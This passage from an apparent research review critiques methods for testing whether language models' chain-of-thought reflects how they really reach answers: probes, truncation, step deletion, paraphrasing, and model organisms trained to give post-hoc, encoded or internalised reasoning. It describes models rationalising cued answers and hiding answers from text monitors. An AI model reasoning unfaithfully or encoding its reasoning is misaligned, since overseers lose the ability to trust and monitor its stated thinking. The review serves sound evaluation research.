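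Even when answers are consistent, a probe may be detecting something other than a decision the model has already made. On easy questions the model's final answer is usually correct, so any feature of the activations that correlates with the correct answer will also predict the model's answer. A sentence about an iPhone at Iwo Jima probably activates the concept of impossibility in any competent model, whether or not the model relies on its reasoning. When Cox and colleagues translated their probe directions into words, "impossible" was among the top results for Anachronisms. They conclude that the probes find concepts relevant to the task rather than a feature that means "my answer is A".

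They also found that changing the reasoning could overturn these early answers. On Anachronisms, where the AUC was about 0.99, replacing the model's reasoning with a subtly wrong version changed 52% to 78% of answers, depending on the model.

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, probes on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B recovered which option a cue had pointed to more than 86% of the time from activations at the end of the reasoning. Accuracy was high even when the model had not followed the cue. So if a testbed's prompt contains the answer, a probe will probably recover that answer whether or not the model relies on it.

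Other probes in the paper used activations from before the reasoning to predict whether a model would switch to the cued answer. They were about as accurate as GPT-5 nano, a small language model, was when it read the whole chain of thought. But the probes might only be detecting that the model is unsure of the question, which presumably makes it easier to sway, so the switch needn't have been settled in advance.

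*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a case where an early reading of a model's activations predicted a different final answer from the one the model gave. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 attempts. Jo then tried to predict the recommendation using an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle answered "walk" in 10 of the 16 tested attempts that ended in walking, but also in 5 of the 6 that ended in driving. On unrelated text, it answered "walk" only 17% of the time.

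Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it. But the oracle was still answering "walk" immediately before the model recommended driving, so it may have been detecting the topic's association with walking rather than a decision. The sample is very small, and the oracle was sensitive to the question's wording. When the text already contained the recommendation to walk, the oracle identified it in 11 of 16 cases with one question and in 2 of 16 with another.

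### Performative reasoning

A probe at the start of the reasoning misses answers that a model settles on soon afterwards. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b, throughout their reasoning. They did this in three ways: with a probe, by making the model answer immediately, and with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text so far and could reply that it didn't yet indicate an answer. They call reasoning performative when the probe or the immediate answer is much more accurate than the monitor, because the model then seems to have an answer that it hasn't disclosed.

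Ordinary probes, which use the activations at a single token, did little better than chance. The researchers instead used attention probes, which combine the activations from all the tokens so far and learn which ones to weight most heavily.

The reasoning was more performative on easier questions. On a cleaned-up version of MMLU, where most questions test recall, the probe was accurate from the beginning and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA, the probe and the monitor both started near chance and improved at more similar rates. The table shows the difference between these rates of improvement, averaged over the reasoning.

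| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

This number alone can be misleading because it doesn't measure the gap between the probe and the monitor. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the number would be zero, even though the model would seem to be withholding its answer. A validation should therefore compare the full accuracy curves.

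The definition of performative reasoning is also broad. It would include a model that has a good guess and then checks it carefully, even if the check would have caught a mistake. In one example, the probe was over 90% confident about the meaning of a historical term from the first step, while R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, which looks like a performance. In another example, about Python, the probe's prediction was at first the answer for an older version of the language. The prediction changed at about the point where R1 noted the difference between versions, so the written reasoning seems to have mattered.

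Boppana and colleagues argue that written signs of a change of mind, such as backtracking, usually reflect real uncertainty. In the 215 of 522 R1 responses on MMLU where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, these signs appeared 0.020 times per step, compared with 0.045 in the other responses. This supports the argument to some extent, but the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts is too strong. The confident responses still contain them nearly half as often as the others, so some of the written doubt has no obvious internal counterpart.

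On MMLU, the probe could predict the final answer earlier in R1 than in smaller models distilled from it (trained on its outputs). In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, its accuracy started near chance. Boppana and colleagues attribute this to difficulty, since a question that R1 can answer from memory may require a small model to reason. A small model tested on the reference model's questions may therefore look less performative than it would on questions matched to its own ability.

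*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies what models write after they appear to have committed to an answer. The researchers tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. After each step, they converted the model's activations into word probabilities and counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. They also checked whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. The two indicators agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the internal probability was barely changing, which they interpret as the model continuing to write after it had committed.

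Some of their evidence supports this. When they replaced the text of steps that showed only this kind of mismatch, accuracy hardly changed. But a probability can also be stable at a low value. In addition, 85% of these mismatches occurred without what they call premature convergence, where the model settles on the answer at least two steps before writing it. The method also tracks the correct answer rather than the model's own answer, so it isn't suited to studying a model that follows a wrong cue.

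They also removed the direction corresponding to the answer from the model's activations. In a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on one task. This looks like the steering that Cox and colleagues couldn't achieve in gpt-oss-20b. However, removing that direction in a late layer may do little more than stop the model from writing the answer word. The 55% figure also comes from 20 questions and the strongest of several settings.

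The difference between Qwen2.5 models and versions distilled from R1 depended on model size. At 32 billion parameters, the distilled version had a smaller share of mismatches with a stable internal probability (37.4% compared with 57.6%) and a larger share of confident disagreements between the internal answer and the text (28.9% compared with 7.1%). At 7 billion parameters, the share of mismatches with a stable internal probability was slightly larger in the distilled version (57.9% compared with 53.0%). A 7-billion-parameter testbed might therefore miss a change that similar training produces in a larger model.

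### Locking or nudging

These studies mostly concern questions without a cue. When a question includes a cue, the main alternative to locking is nudging, in which the cue's influence builds up sentence by sentence. Copying cued reasoning into a prompt without the cue can't distinguish the two, because either process could produce the result.

An experimenter can separate the two by measuring how a model's commitment to the cued answer changes as it reasons. After each sentence of the chain of thought, the experimenter samples many continuations with the cue still in the prompt and records $p_t$, the share that end at the cued answer, where $t$ is the number of sentences written so far.

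| Process | $p_t$ before any reasoning | $p_t$ during the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answer locked from the start | Near 0% or 100% | Hardly changes |
| Sudden commitment partway through | In between | One large jump |
| Nudging | Usually in between | Many small changes |

Looking at individual chains is important because the average can rise smoothly even if every chain jumps suddenly, as long as the jumps come at different sentences. Nudging would produce a similar curve. So the smooth curves that Boppana and colleagues found on GPQA-Diamond don't show that R1 reaches its answers gradually.

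It is also a mistake to study only the chains that ended at the cued answer. Those have to finish at 100%, so $p_t$ will rise in them unless it was already there. Over all chains from the same prompt, the average should stay flat, because today's probability is already the average of the probabilities that could follow it:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[p_{t+1} \mid \text{text up to sentence } t\right] = p_t$$

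With 100 continuations per sentence, estimates near 50% for two neighbouring sentences can differ by about 14 points by chance. A large jump will stand out from this noise, but a series of 3-point nudges won't, so it may be better to measure less often with more continuations each time.

If $p_t$ starts near 100%, the model may have been locked into the cued answer, or many small nudges during the reasoning may reliably add up to that answer. Making the model answer before it writes anything would help tell these apart, because a locked model should give the cued answer immediately, while a nudged one often won't.

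Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that reasoning models commit to an answer suddenly. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and measured the model's confidence in the answer it then gave. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The largest rise usually came after 43–68% of the reasoning in gpt-oss-20b and 13–23% in gemma-4-26B, so both models seem to settle on their answers well before they finish writing their reasoning.

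This doesn't rule out cues nudging a model toward an answer. Scalena and colleagues left out cases where the model was right without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than half. That removes many answers that were fixed from the start and guarantees a substantial rise in confidence in every remaining case. Many of their questions were also mathematical, and a model may have no answer to a mathematical problem until it completes a particular calculation. A professor's opinion on a multiple-choice question could influence the model's answer more gradually.

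*Catching rationalization in the act* found that the cued option was easy to recover from activations at the start of the reasoning, close to impossible in the middle, and easy again near the end. This seems to count against locking, since we might expect a settled answer to be recoverable throughout. But these probes used one token at a time, and in Boppana and colleagues' work single-token probes failed where attention probes succeeded. A transformer can attend to earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to represent its answer at every token. Researchers tracking locking over time should use attention probes on both models before concluding that an answer has disappeared.

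### Rationalisation without a planted cue

Models can also favour an answer without a planted cue. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Answering "yes" to both, or "no" to both, is contradictory. If a model does this systematically and argues plausibly each time, it may be justifying a preference for "yes" or "no" that it doesn't disclose.

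Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, nearly always answered "no" when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly reasoned that the river is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it again answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts, often arguing that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

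The researchers used 4,834 pairs and sampled ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model had a general bias towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type, and the model did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that bias.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
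| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget | 0.04% |

These rates are from the 2026 version of the paper. Earlier versions gave rates from 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell to between 0.04% and 13.5% after the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions. A testbed designed to match the older figures would be far too unfaithful to resemble reasoning models.

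Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a question's wording might affect which facts a model recalls, without any rationalisation. Their best evidence against this comes from pairs where the model used the same facts but argued differently. Among the eight models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the median share of such cases was 18%. But every unfaithful pair from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro involved inconsistent facts, so differences in recall could still explain these reasoning models' few failures.

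They also looked for the bias inside Llama 3.3 70B before it began to reason. Their best probe explained about 67% of the variation in how often the model answered "yes" to different types of question, including types the probe hadn't been trained on. This suggests that some of the bias exists before the reasoning is written, though the figure is probably somewhat optimistic because it is the best of many combinations of layer and token. They didn't steer the model along the probe's direction, so we don't know whether that direction affects its answers.

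The low rates for reasoning models are compatible with the performative reasoning that Boppana and colleagues found in R1. Arcuschin and colleagues' test detects a prior preference only when it leads to wrong answers. A model that reaches the right answer immediately and then writes a long derivation will pass. A testbed could therefore match a reference model on reversed questions but differ greatly in how early it reaches its answers, or the reverse.

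Matching such low rates also takes a lot of data. At R1's rate of 0.37%, an experimenter would need about 27,000 question pairs to find 100 unfaithful ones, or 540,000 responses at ten per question. Comparing the two models only on the types of question where the reference model is most biased may require less data, as long as the experimenter chooses the types on one set of questions and measures the rates on another.

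## Cutting the reasoning short

Truncation is a simpler test than probing or steering. An experimenter stops the written reasoning partway, makes the model answer immediately, and checks whether the answer matches the one it gave after the full chain of thought. If the answers usually match even after an early cut, the text after the cut probably had little effect on the answer.

### The original experiment

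The test comes from Lanham and colleagues, who ran it on their 175-billion-parameter model with eight multiple-choice tasks. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question and cut each one after every sentence, including a cut that left no reasoning. After each cut, they asked for the single most likely answer and recorded the probability of each option. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

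Plotting the share of answers that match the full-reasoning answer against the share of reasoning kept gives a curve that ends at 100%. A larger area over the curve, measured up to a flat line at 100%, means that the answers depended more on the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues also ran a variant in which another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake and the original model continued from there.

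| Task | Area, reasoning cut short | Area, mistake added |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the bottom three tasks, the chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA it changed the answer more than 60% of the time, and truncated reasoning rarely led to the original answer if the cut came before the last two sentences. The same model can therefore look almost entirely post-hoc on one task and heavily dependent on its reasoning on another. Dependence also varied with model size, so a testbed and a reference model need tasks of matched difficulty before their curves can be usefully compared.

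### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter cuts the reasoning of three models at the same five points and gets these invented rates of agreement with the original answer:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Model C | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 |

If $m_0, \ldots, m_4$ are the five rates and we join them with straight lines, the area over the curve is

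$$A = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{4} 0.25 \times \frac{m_{i-1} + m_i}{2}.$$

This is about 0.31 (1 − 0.694) for model A and about 0.03 for model B, so model B almost always has its final answer before it writes anything.

The curves for models A and C have the same area, but model A's agreement rises steadily, while model C's stays flat and then jumps in the last quarter. A testbed like C would pass a comparison of areas with a reference model like A, so the equivalence margin should apply at each cut rather than to the area alone.

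The largest possible area also depends on the number of answer options. A model that guesses among four options until the end matches its final answer about 25% of the time, which gives an area of 0.66 with these cuts. With ten options, the area is 0.79. Comparing the two models therefore requires questions with the same number of options, and the same cuts.

### Why one written step gives no curve

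In the arithmetic testbed, the model writes a single step, such as 18 − 19, so an experimenter can only keep or remove the whole step. Agreement is 100% by definition when the step is kept, so the only measured number is the agreement when it is removed. A straight line between the two would not show when the answer became fixed. Even the measured number is doubtful, because the model has only seen a written step in that position and may produce one instead of an answer. The non-flip rate is a better measure for this testbed.

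Testbeds with longer chains do have curves. The group multiplication task is especially useful because we know roughly what its curve should look like. On a long input, the model can't work out the final product until few enough elements remain for it to combine them in one pass, so agreement should stay near chance for most of the chain and rise near the end. If it doesn't, the truncation procedure is probably faulty.

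### What truncation finds in reasoning models

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, cut the reasoning of three Qwen3 models after every sentence. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. The rate varied widely by task. The answer hardly ever changed when the model had to choose a software tool, but it changed about half the time on multiple-choice questions.

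On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the models also switched briefly to another answer and back about three times per chain. Datta and colleagues smooth out these switches by counting a new answer only once it has lasted several consecutive sentences. Estimates of when each model settles on its answer should use the same smoothing for both models, since a single brief switch late in the chain can make an early decision look late.

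Accuracy rises more steeply with reasoning length on harder questions. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, stopped Qwen3-14B's reasoning after fixed numbers of tokens on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option version of MMLU. Accuracy was 50.4% with no reasoning, 60.0% at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192, which is almost the same as with the full chain.

Fixed token counts cause a problem of their own, because some chains finish before the cut. On GPQA-Diamond, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's chains were still running at 8,192 tokens, and those were presumably for the hardest questions. Cutting each chain at a percentage of its length avoids comparing a shrinking set of difficult questions with the full set.

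Accuracy can't replace agreement in these comparisons, because what matters for faithfulness is whether the answer changes. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports that nearly half of originally correct solutions stayed correct when models kept only the first quarter of their reasoning. But cutting also turned some wrong answers into right ones, which raises accuracy while lowering agreement.

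The two measures differ most in *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026), which limited four frontier models to between 10% and 70% of the tokens they would normally use on mathematics problems. With half its usual budget, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 17% right when it reasoned and 53% when told to answer directly. Grok 4.1 still got 80–90% right with 30% of its budget. Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads models, but they don't describe a separate step for obtaining an answer when the budget runs out, so many of the failures may be chains that ended before the model gave an answer. This kind of test works on closed models, but its results can't be compared with a truncation curve.

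### Altering or deleting single steps

Truncation removes everything after a point, so it can't show which steps matter. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) inserted misleading steps into the reasoning of six open models and let them continue. One kind of step relabelled the answer options, so that A became B, B became C, and so on. The researchers counted a model as faithful if its reasoning identified the error and its conclusion stayed the same, or if its reasoning followed the step and its conclusion changed to fit.

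On GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 46% for a 7-billion-parameter model to 58% for QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B scored 69% when the relabelling was phrased as a second thought and 40% when it was phrased as ordinary reasoning, so any comparison between models needs to use the same wording for both. A small testbed may also score lower only because it is worse at keeping track of long text.

Xiong and colleagues also changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and checked whether the final answer followed it. OR1, a 32-billion-parameter distilled model given further reinforcement learning, followed the altered conclusion less often than the distilled model did before that training (30% versus 41% on GPQA-Diamond, and 50% versus 82% on MMLU). They interpret this as weaker dependence on the reasoning, but it could also mean that OR1 gives more weight to the earlier argument than to a last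 line that contradicts it. Under either interpretation, a testbed without reinforcement learning may respond differently from a reference model that has had it.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, delete one sentence at a time and ask for the answer again. Their score is

$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency}),$$

where necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer and sufficiency is the share that lead to the original answer on their own. They tested 16 models and concluded that most write decorative reasoning, while those trained to reason by reinforcement learning really use their steps. On a task of labelling film reviews positive or negative, GPT-5.4 scored 0.00 and o4-mini 0.87.

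The o4-mini result is hard to believe. Its sufficiency on this task was 1.6%, so when given the review and one sentence of reasoning, it almost never gave its original answer. With only two possible answers, a coin flip would match about half the time. Most likely, many replies contained no answer the scoring program could read, and the program counted these as changed answers. Two other models, Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5, scored 0–1% on the same two-way task when told to answer directly, which is also far below chance. Basu and Chakraborty report one scoring error of this sort on a news classification task, where correcting it lowered Claude Opus's necessity from 73% to 3.5%. Deletion tests should count unreadable answers separately.

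Low necessity scores are also ambiguous, because a model may give two reasons for an answer, either of which would be enough. Deleting any one sentence then leaves the other reason intact, so necessity is zero. Basu and Chakraborty argue that $k$ independent lines of reasoning could reduce necessity only to about $1/k$, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would require an implausible 1,000 of them, but this limit doesn't hold when each line is sufficient by itself.

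The score also excludes responses with fewer than two steps. This rules out the arithmetic testbed and drops cases where a model answers immediately, which may be those where the answer was most firmly fixed.

A more graded measure comes from Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They put an error into one step, drop all later steps, and measure how far the model's preference for the correct answer falls:

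$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{corrupt}}}{|M_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100.$$

Here $M$ is the gap between the model's internal score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one. (The paper first divides $M$ by a constant for each model, but the constant cancels out in the ratio.) A value of 100 means the preference has disappeared, and a negative value means it has grown.

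On grade-school mathematics, the value was about 96 for two instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. On a logic task, Gemma-2-9B was 99% accurate with a value of −52, so damaging its reasoning made it more confident in the right answer. Models of similar size can therefore differ widely, but none of these three is a reasoning model.

Ye and colleagues also report that the most influential step consistently comes 70–85% of the way through the chain. Their table gives positions from 63% to 100%, so a testbed shouldn't have to reproduce the 70–85% range. As they acknowledge, a low value may mean that the model relies little on the corrupted step, or that the earlier steps had already given it enough information. A high value is also ambiguous, because the preference may fall due to the error or because the later steps are missing. Cutting the chain at the same place without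 corrupting the step would help separate those two causes.

### Reasoning that continues after the stop

Reasoning models write a special marker when they finish reasoning and begin their answer. To cut the reasoning short, experimenters usually insert this marker themselves. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* that the model sometimes keeps reasoning in the answer and later writes a second marker of its own.

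This happened, on average across five benchmarks, in 1–3% of cases for Qwen3-14B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 16–28% for a 14-billion-parameter distilled model, and 23–34% for QwQ-32B. It never happened when a model had ended its reasoning naturally. It was more common after earlier cuts, reaching about 40% on one mathematics benchmark when the cut removed at least nine-tenths of the 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning. In the affected cases on competition problems, that model typically wrote 4,674 more tokens before the second marker. These cuts came at points where the model already seemed sure of its answer, so cuts at fixed percentages might cause the problem more often.

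A model that finishes its cut-off reasoning in the answer will usually reach its original conclusion, so it will look less dependent on its reasoning than it is. If model A from the worked example resumes reasoning in 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of cases at the first four cuts, and always returns to its original answer, its agreement rises to 0.61, 0.65, 0.76 and 0.91. The area over the curve falls from 0.31 to 0.22, although the model's dependence on its reasoning hasn't changed. If the reference model does this and the testbed doesn't, a testbed with post-hoc reasoning will appear to resemble the reference model more than it does.

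Counting second markers isn't enough to detect the problem. According to a survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models can also resume reasoning without writing another marker. Koh and colleagues compared several remedies on the 14-billion-parameter distilled model:

| Remedy | Cases with a second marker | Average answer length (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
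| None | 16.3% | 1,252 | 73.3% |
| Insert the marker twice | 4.4% | 761 | 73.3% |
| Add a phrase before the marker that leads into the answer | 0.1% | 444 | 74.6% |
| Start the answer with a box for the result | 1.6% | 136 | 74.2% |
| Forbid a second marker | 0.0% | 2,189 | 69.4% |

Forbidding the marker removes the evidence but not the reasoning, since the answers get longer.

For multiple-choice questions, the safest control is to read the probability of each option at the first token of the answer, so the model can't write anything more. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023, and Carlon and colleagues do it for reasoning models, where it gave the model's natural answer in 98.3–100% of cases when applied to finished chains. For open-ended questions, an experimenter can supply the start of the answer, allow only enough tokens to complete it, and score the first result the model gives.

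This control can create a different error if models normally do some of their reasoning in the answer. *OS-Pruner* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter distilled model that went over how to multiply polynomials in its reasoning but did the multiplication only in the answer section. Xiong and colleagues altered the conclusion of the reasoning on GPQA-Diamond and found that forcing an immediate answer then changed the result in 16% of cases for QwQ-32B, 51% for the smallest model and around 30% for the other four. The experimenter should therefore also force an answer after the complete reasoning, use it as the original answer for the curve, and report how often it differs from the model's unforced answer.

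### Cut text as unfamiliar input

Reasoning cut off in the middle is one kind of unfamiliar input that Liu and colleagues warn about. The cut can change the answer just by confusing the model, which makes the model look more dependent on its reasoning than it is. This effect may be larger in small models. Boppana and colleagues forced early answers from DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled versions, and found that the smaller the model, the worse these answers did relative to probes. They suggest that the unfamiliar prompt may be the reason.

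Training can make a model familiar with shortened reasoning. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes teaching models to give their usual answer from only the first part of their reasoning. After this training, they lost much less accuracy when their reasoning was cut short. They may have learned to do more of the work internally as well as to handle the format. Two models' curves can therefore differ because only one was trained on shortened reasoning. Giving the testbed the same training would be a poor remedy, since it also made the models' uncut reasoning shorter and could change the unfaithfulness under study.

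A better control is to measure how much odd text lowers each model's accuracy. Carlon and colleagues replaced the partial reasoning with text of the same length, using either reasoning from another question, the original tokens in random order, or random tokens. Reasoning from another question lowered accuracy by about 18 points in both Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b, more than either kind of scrambled text did. So the models were using the content of the partial reasoning about the question. An experimenter can run the random-token version on the testbed and the reference model and compare each result with that model's accuracy without any reasoning. If random tokens lower one model's accuracy much more than the other's, part of any difference between their truncation curves probably comes from sensitivity to strange input.

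The experimenter can also sample continuations from the cut, as in the test for nudging, and record how many reach the original answer, instead of forcing an answer. All the text is then the model's own. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that hand-made edits to the reasoning had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with resampling.

Forced answers are still useful alongside resampling, because resampling can't show whether a model already has its answer or will reliably reach it later. Suppose both models return to their original answer in 95% of continuations from the 25% point, but forced answers match the original in 90% of cases for the testbed and 40% for the reference model. If the random-token control shows no large difference in how the two models handle strange text, then the testbed probably already has its answer at that point, while the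 reference model probably still needs the rest of its reasoning.

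## Rewording and replacing the reasoning

Truncation shows whether an answer depends on the text after the cut, but not which property of that text matters. An experimenter can test this by changing the reasoning without shortening it. One way is to paraphrase the reasoning. If the answer then changes, it may have depended on particular words, as in encoded reasoning. Another way is to replace the reasoning with different content of the same length, such as reasoning about an unrelated problem. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the original content. The experimenter can also edit a single claim, such as an intermediate total, and check whether the answer changes to match.

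### Organisms built to fail each test

Liu and colleagues built model organisms to check whether researchers can tell different faults apart by paraphrasing, replacing and removing the reasoning. They started from OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, and chose three tasks that are very hard without written reasoning.

| Task | What the model has to do | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
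|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Alternation | Find the fewest swaps that make a string of ones and zeros alternate | 18% | 100% |
| Calendar Arithmetic | Count business days or work out a date | 15% | 93% |
| Largest Island | Find the largest connected area of ones in a grid | 18% | 92.5% |

These accuracies appear to be for Qwen3-4B, the model that Liu and colleagues used to choose the tasks, so OLMo's may differ.

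For each task they trained the post-hoc, encoded and internalised organisms, along with a control model that learned from ordinary questions with correct reasoning and answers. Each model had 5,000 training examples. Using special prompts, they also gave the post-hoc organism the correct answer and asked it for plausible reasoning to support that answer, explained to the encoded organism the convention for disguising its numbers and key terms, and told the internalised organism to write about a different task.

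Each test starts from $p_{\text{orig}}$, the probability that a model gives to its own answer after its own reasoning. Liu and colleagues then measure the probability of the same answer when they tell the model not to reason ($p_{\text{none}}$), when they paraphrase the reasoning ($p_{\text{para}}$), and when they replace it with equally long reasoning from an irrelevant task ($p_{\text{irr}}$). The three scores are

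$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{\log p_{\text{orig}} - \log p_{\text{none}}}{-(\log p_{\text{orig}} + \log p_{\text{none}})},$$

$$\text{Paraphrasability} = \frac{\log p_{\text{para}} - \log p_{\text{orig}}}{-(\log p_{\text{para}} + \log p_{\text{orig}})},$$

$$\text{Substantivity} = \frac{\log p_{\text{orig}} - \log p_{\text{irr}}}{-(\log p_{\text{orig}} + \log p_{\text{irr}})}.$$

All three lie between −1 and 1, and higher values are meant to be healthier. Liu and colleagues expected these results:

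| Reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Positive | About 0 | Positive |
| Encoded | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Internalised | Positive | About 0 | About 0 |
| Post-hoc | About 0 | No prediction | No prediction |

### How the scores changed during training

Liu and colleagues measured the scores before fine-tuning and at four checkpoints during it. They report the change from before fine-tuning as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

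As expected, each organism's intended score fell, and by more than in the control: Necessity in the post-hoc organism, Paraphrasability in the encoded one and Substantivity in the internalised one. However, the encoded organism's Substantivity should have stayed near the baseline, but at the last checkpoint it differed from it in opposite directions on Largest Island and Calendar Arithmetic. The encoded and internalised organisms were also hard to train without losing accuracy, which Liu and colleagues think may explain some of the deviations.

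The paraphrase signal also weakened after the early checkpoints, most visibly on Largest Island. The reason is unclear. The model may have learned to recover the meaning from either wording, or it may have come to rely less on the text. The paraphraser (GPT-4o-mini) was told to preserve the meaning, so it may also have changed less of the text as unfamiliar terms became more common. This fading complicates validation because outsiders usually see a frontier model only after training. A weak paraphrase effect in such a model could mean that it never encoded anything, or that it has reached the stage at which the encoded organism's signal fades.

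In a check with two paraphrasing models and different settings, the encoded organism's average Paraphrasability was close to zero, between −0.020 and −0.048, with a standard deviation of about 0.04 to 0.06. A score of −0.048 corresponds to the probability of an answer falling from 0.90 to about 0.89. With enough questions, an experimenter could still distinguish that average from zero, but under an equivalence margin of 0.05, the encoded organism would match a healthy model.

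### Results that follow from the prompts

The post-hoc result is weaker than it looks because Liu and colleagues measure Necessity in this organism by removing the reasoning but leaving the correct answer in the prompt. The model can copy the answer either way, so the answer's probability should be similar with and without the reasoning, and the score should be near zero. Almost any competent model, including the control and the frontier model the testbed is supposed to resemble, would probably get a similar score with the same prompts. The score moved further from the baseline as training went on, so fine-tuning had some effect, but it may only have taught the model to copy the supplied answer more reliably.

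The choice of tasks adds to the problem. A small model rarely answers these questions correctly without reasoning, so it is unlikely to have the answer in advance unless someone supplies it. In DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, however, performative reasoning was more pronounced on easier questions, and the arithmetic testbed is closer to that situation.

The internalised result has a similar weakness. The Substantivity test keeps the prompt the same and replaces this organism's irrelevant reasoning with other irrelevant reasoning. For questions about strings of ones and zeros, the organism writes about calendars, and the example replacement from Liu and colleagues is also about calendars. The probability of the answer should barely change, whether the organism is working out the answer internally or just guessing. Accuracy can separate these two cases, so the experimenter should compute the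 score only for questions the organism gets right, and check that it gets far more right than it does without any reasoning text.

The Substantivity test seems to have the opposite fault for the post-hoc organism. The replacement prompt comes from the internalised organism and apparently doesn't contain the answer, so a large fall in probability could come from losing the answer rather than the reasoning. This would make a post-hoc model look healthy.

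A better design would test each model with each prompt. If the control also scores near zero on Necessity when its prompt contains the answer, the low score comes from the prompt. If the post-hoc organism's score returns to the control's level when the answer is removed from its prompt, training has taught the model to copy an answer when one is available, not to settle on one by itself. The design would also give the reference model the same prompts, because otherwise differences in score could come from the prompts as well as the models.

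### When a high score means very little

The formula itself causes another problem. Suppose that a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 with reasoning and 0.2 without. Its Necessity is

$$\frac{\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.2}{-(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.2)} = \frac{-0.105 + 1.609}{0.105 + 1.609} \approx 0.88.$$

This seems right, because the reasoning made a large difference. But if the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.99, the score is still about 0.82, although the model is almost certain of its answer either way.

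| Probability with reasoning | Probability without reasoning | Fall in percentage points | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 70 | 0.88 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 18 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.33 |

The reason is that the score depends only on the ratio of the two logarithms. If $r = \log p_{\text{none}} / \log p_{\text{orig}}$, then

$$\text{Necessity} = \frac{r-1}{r+1}.$$

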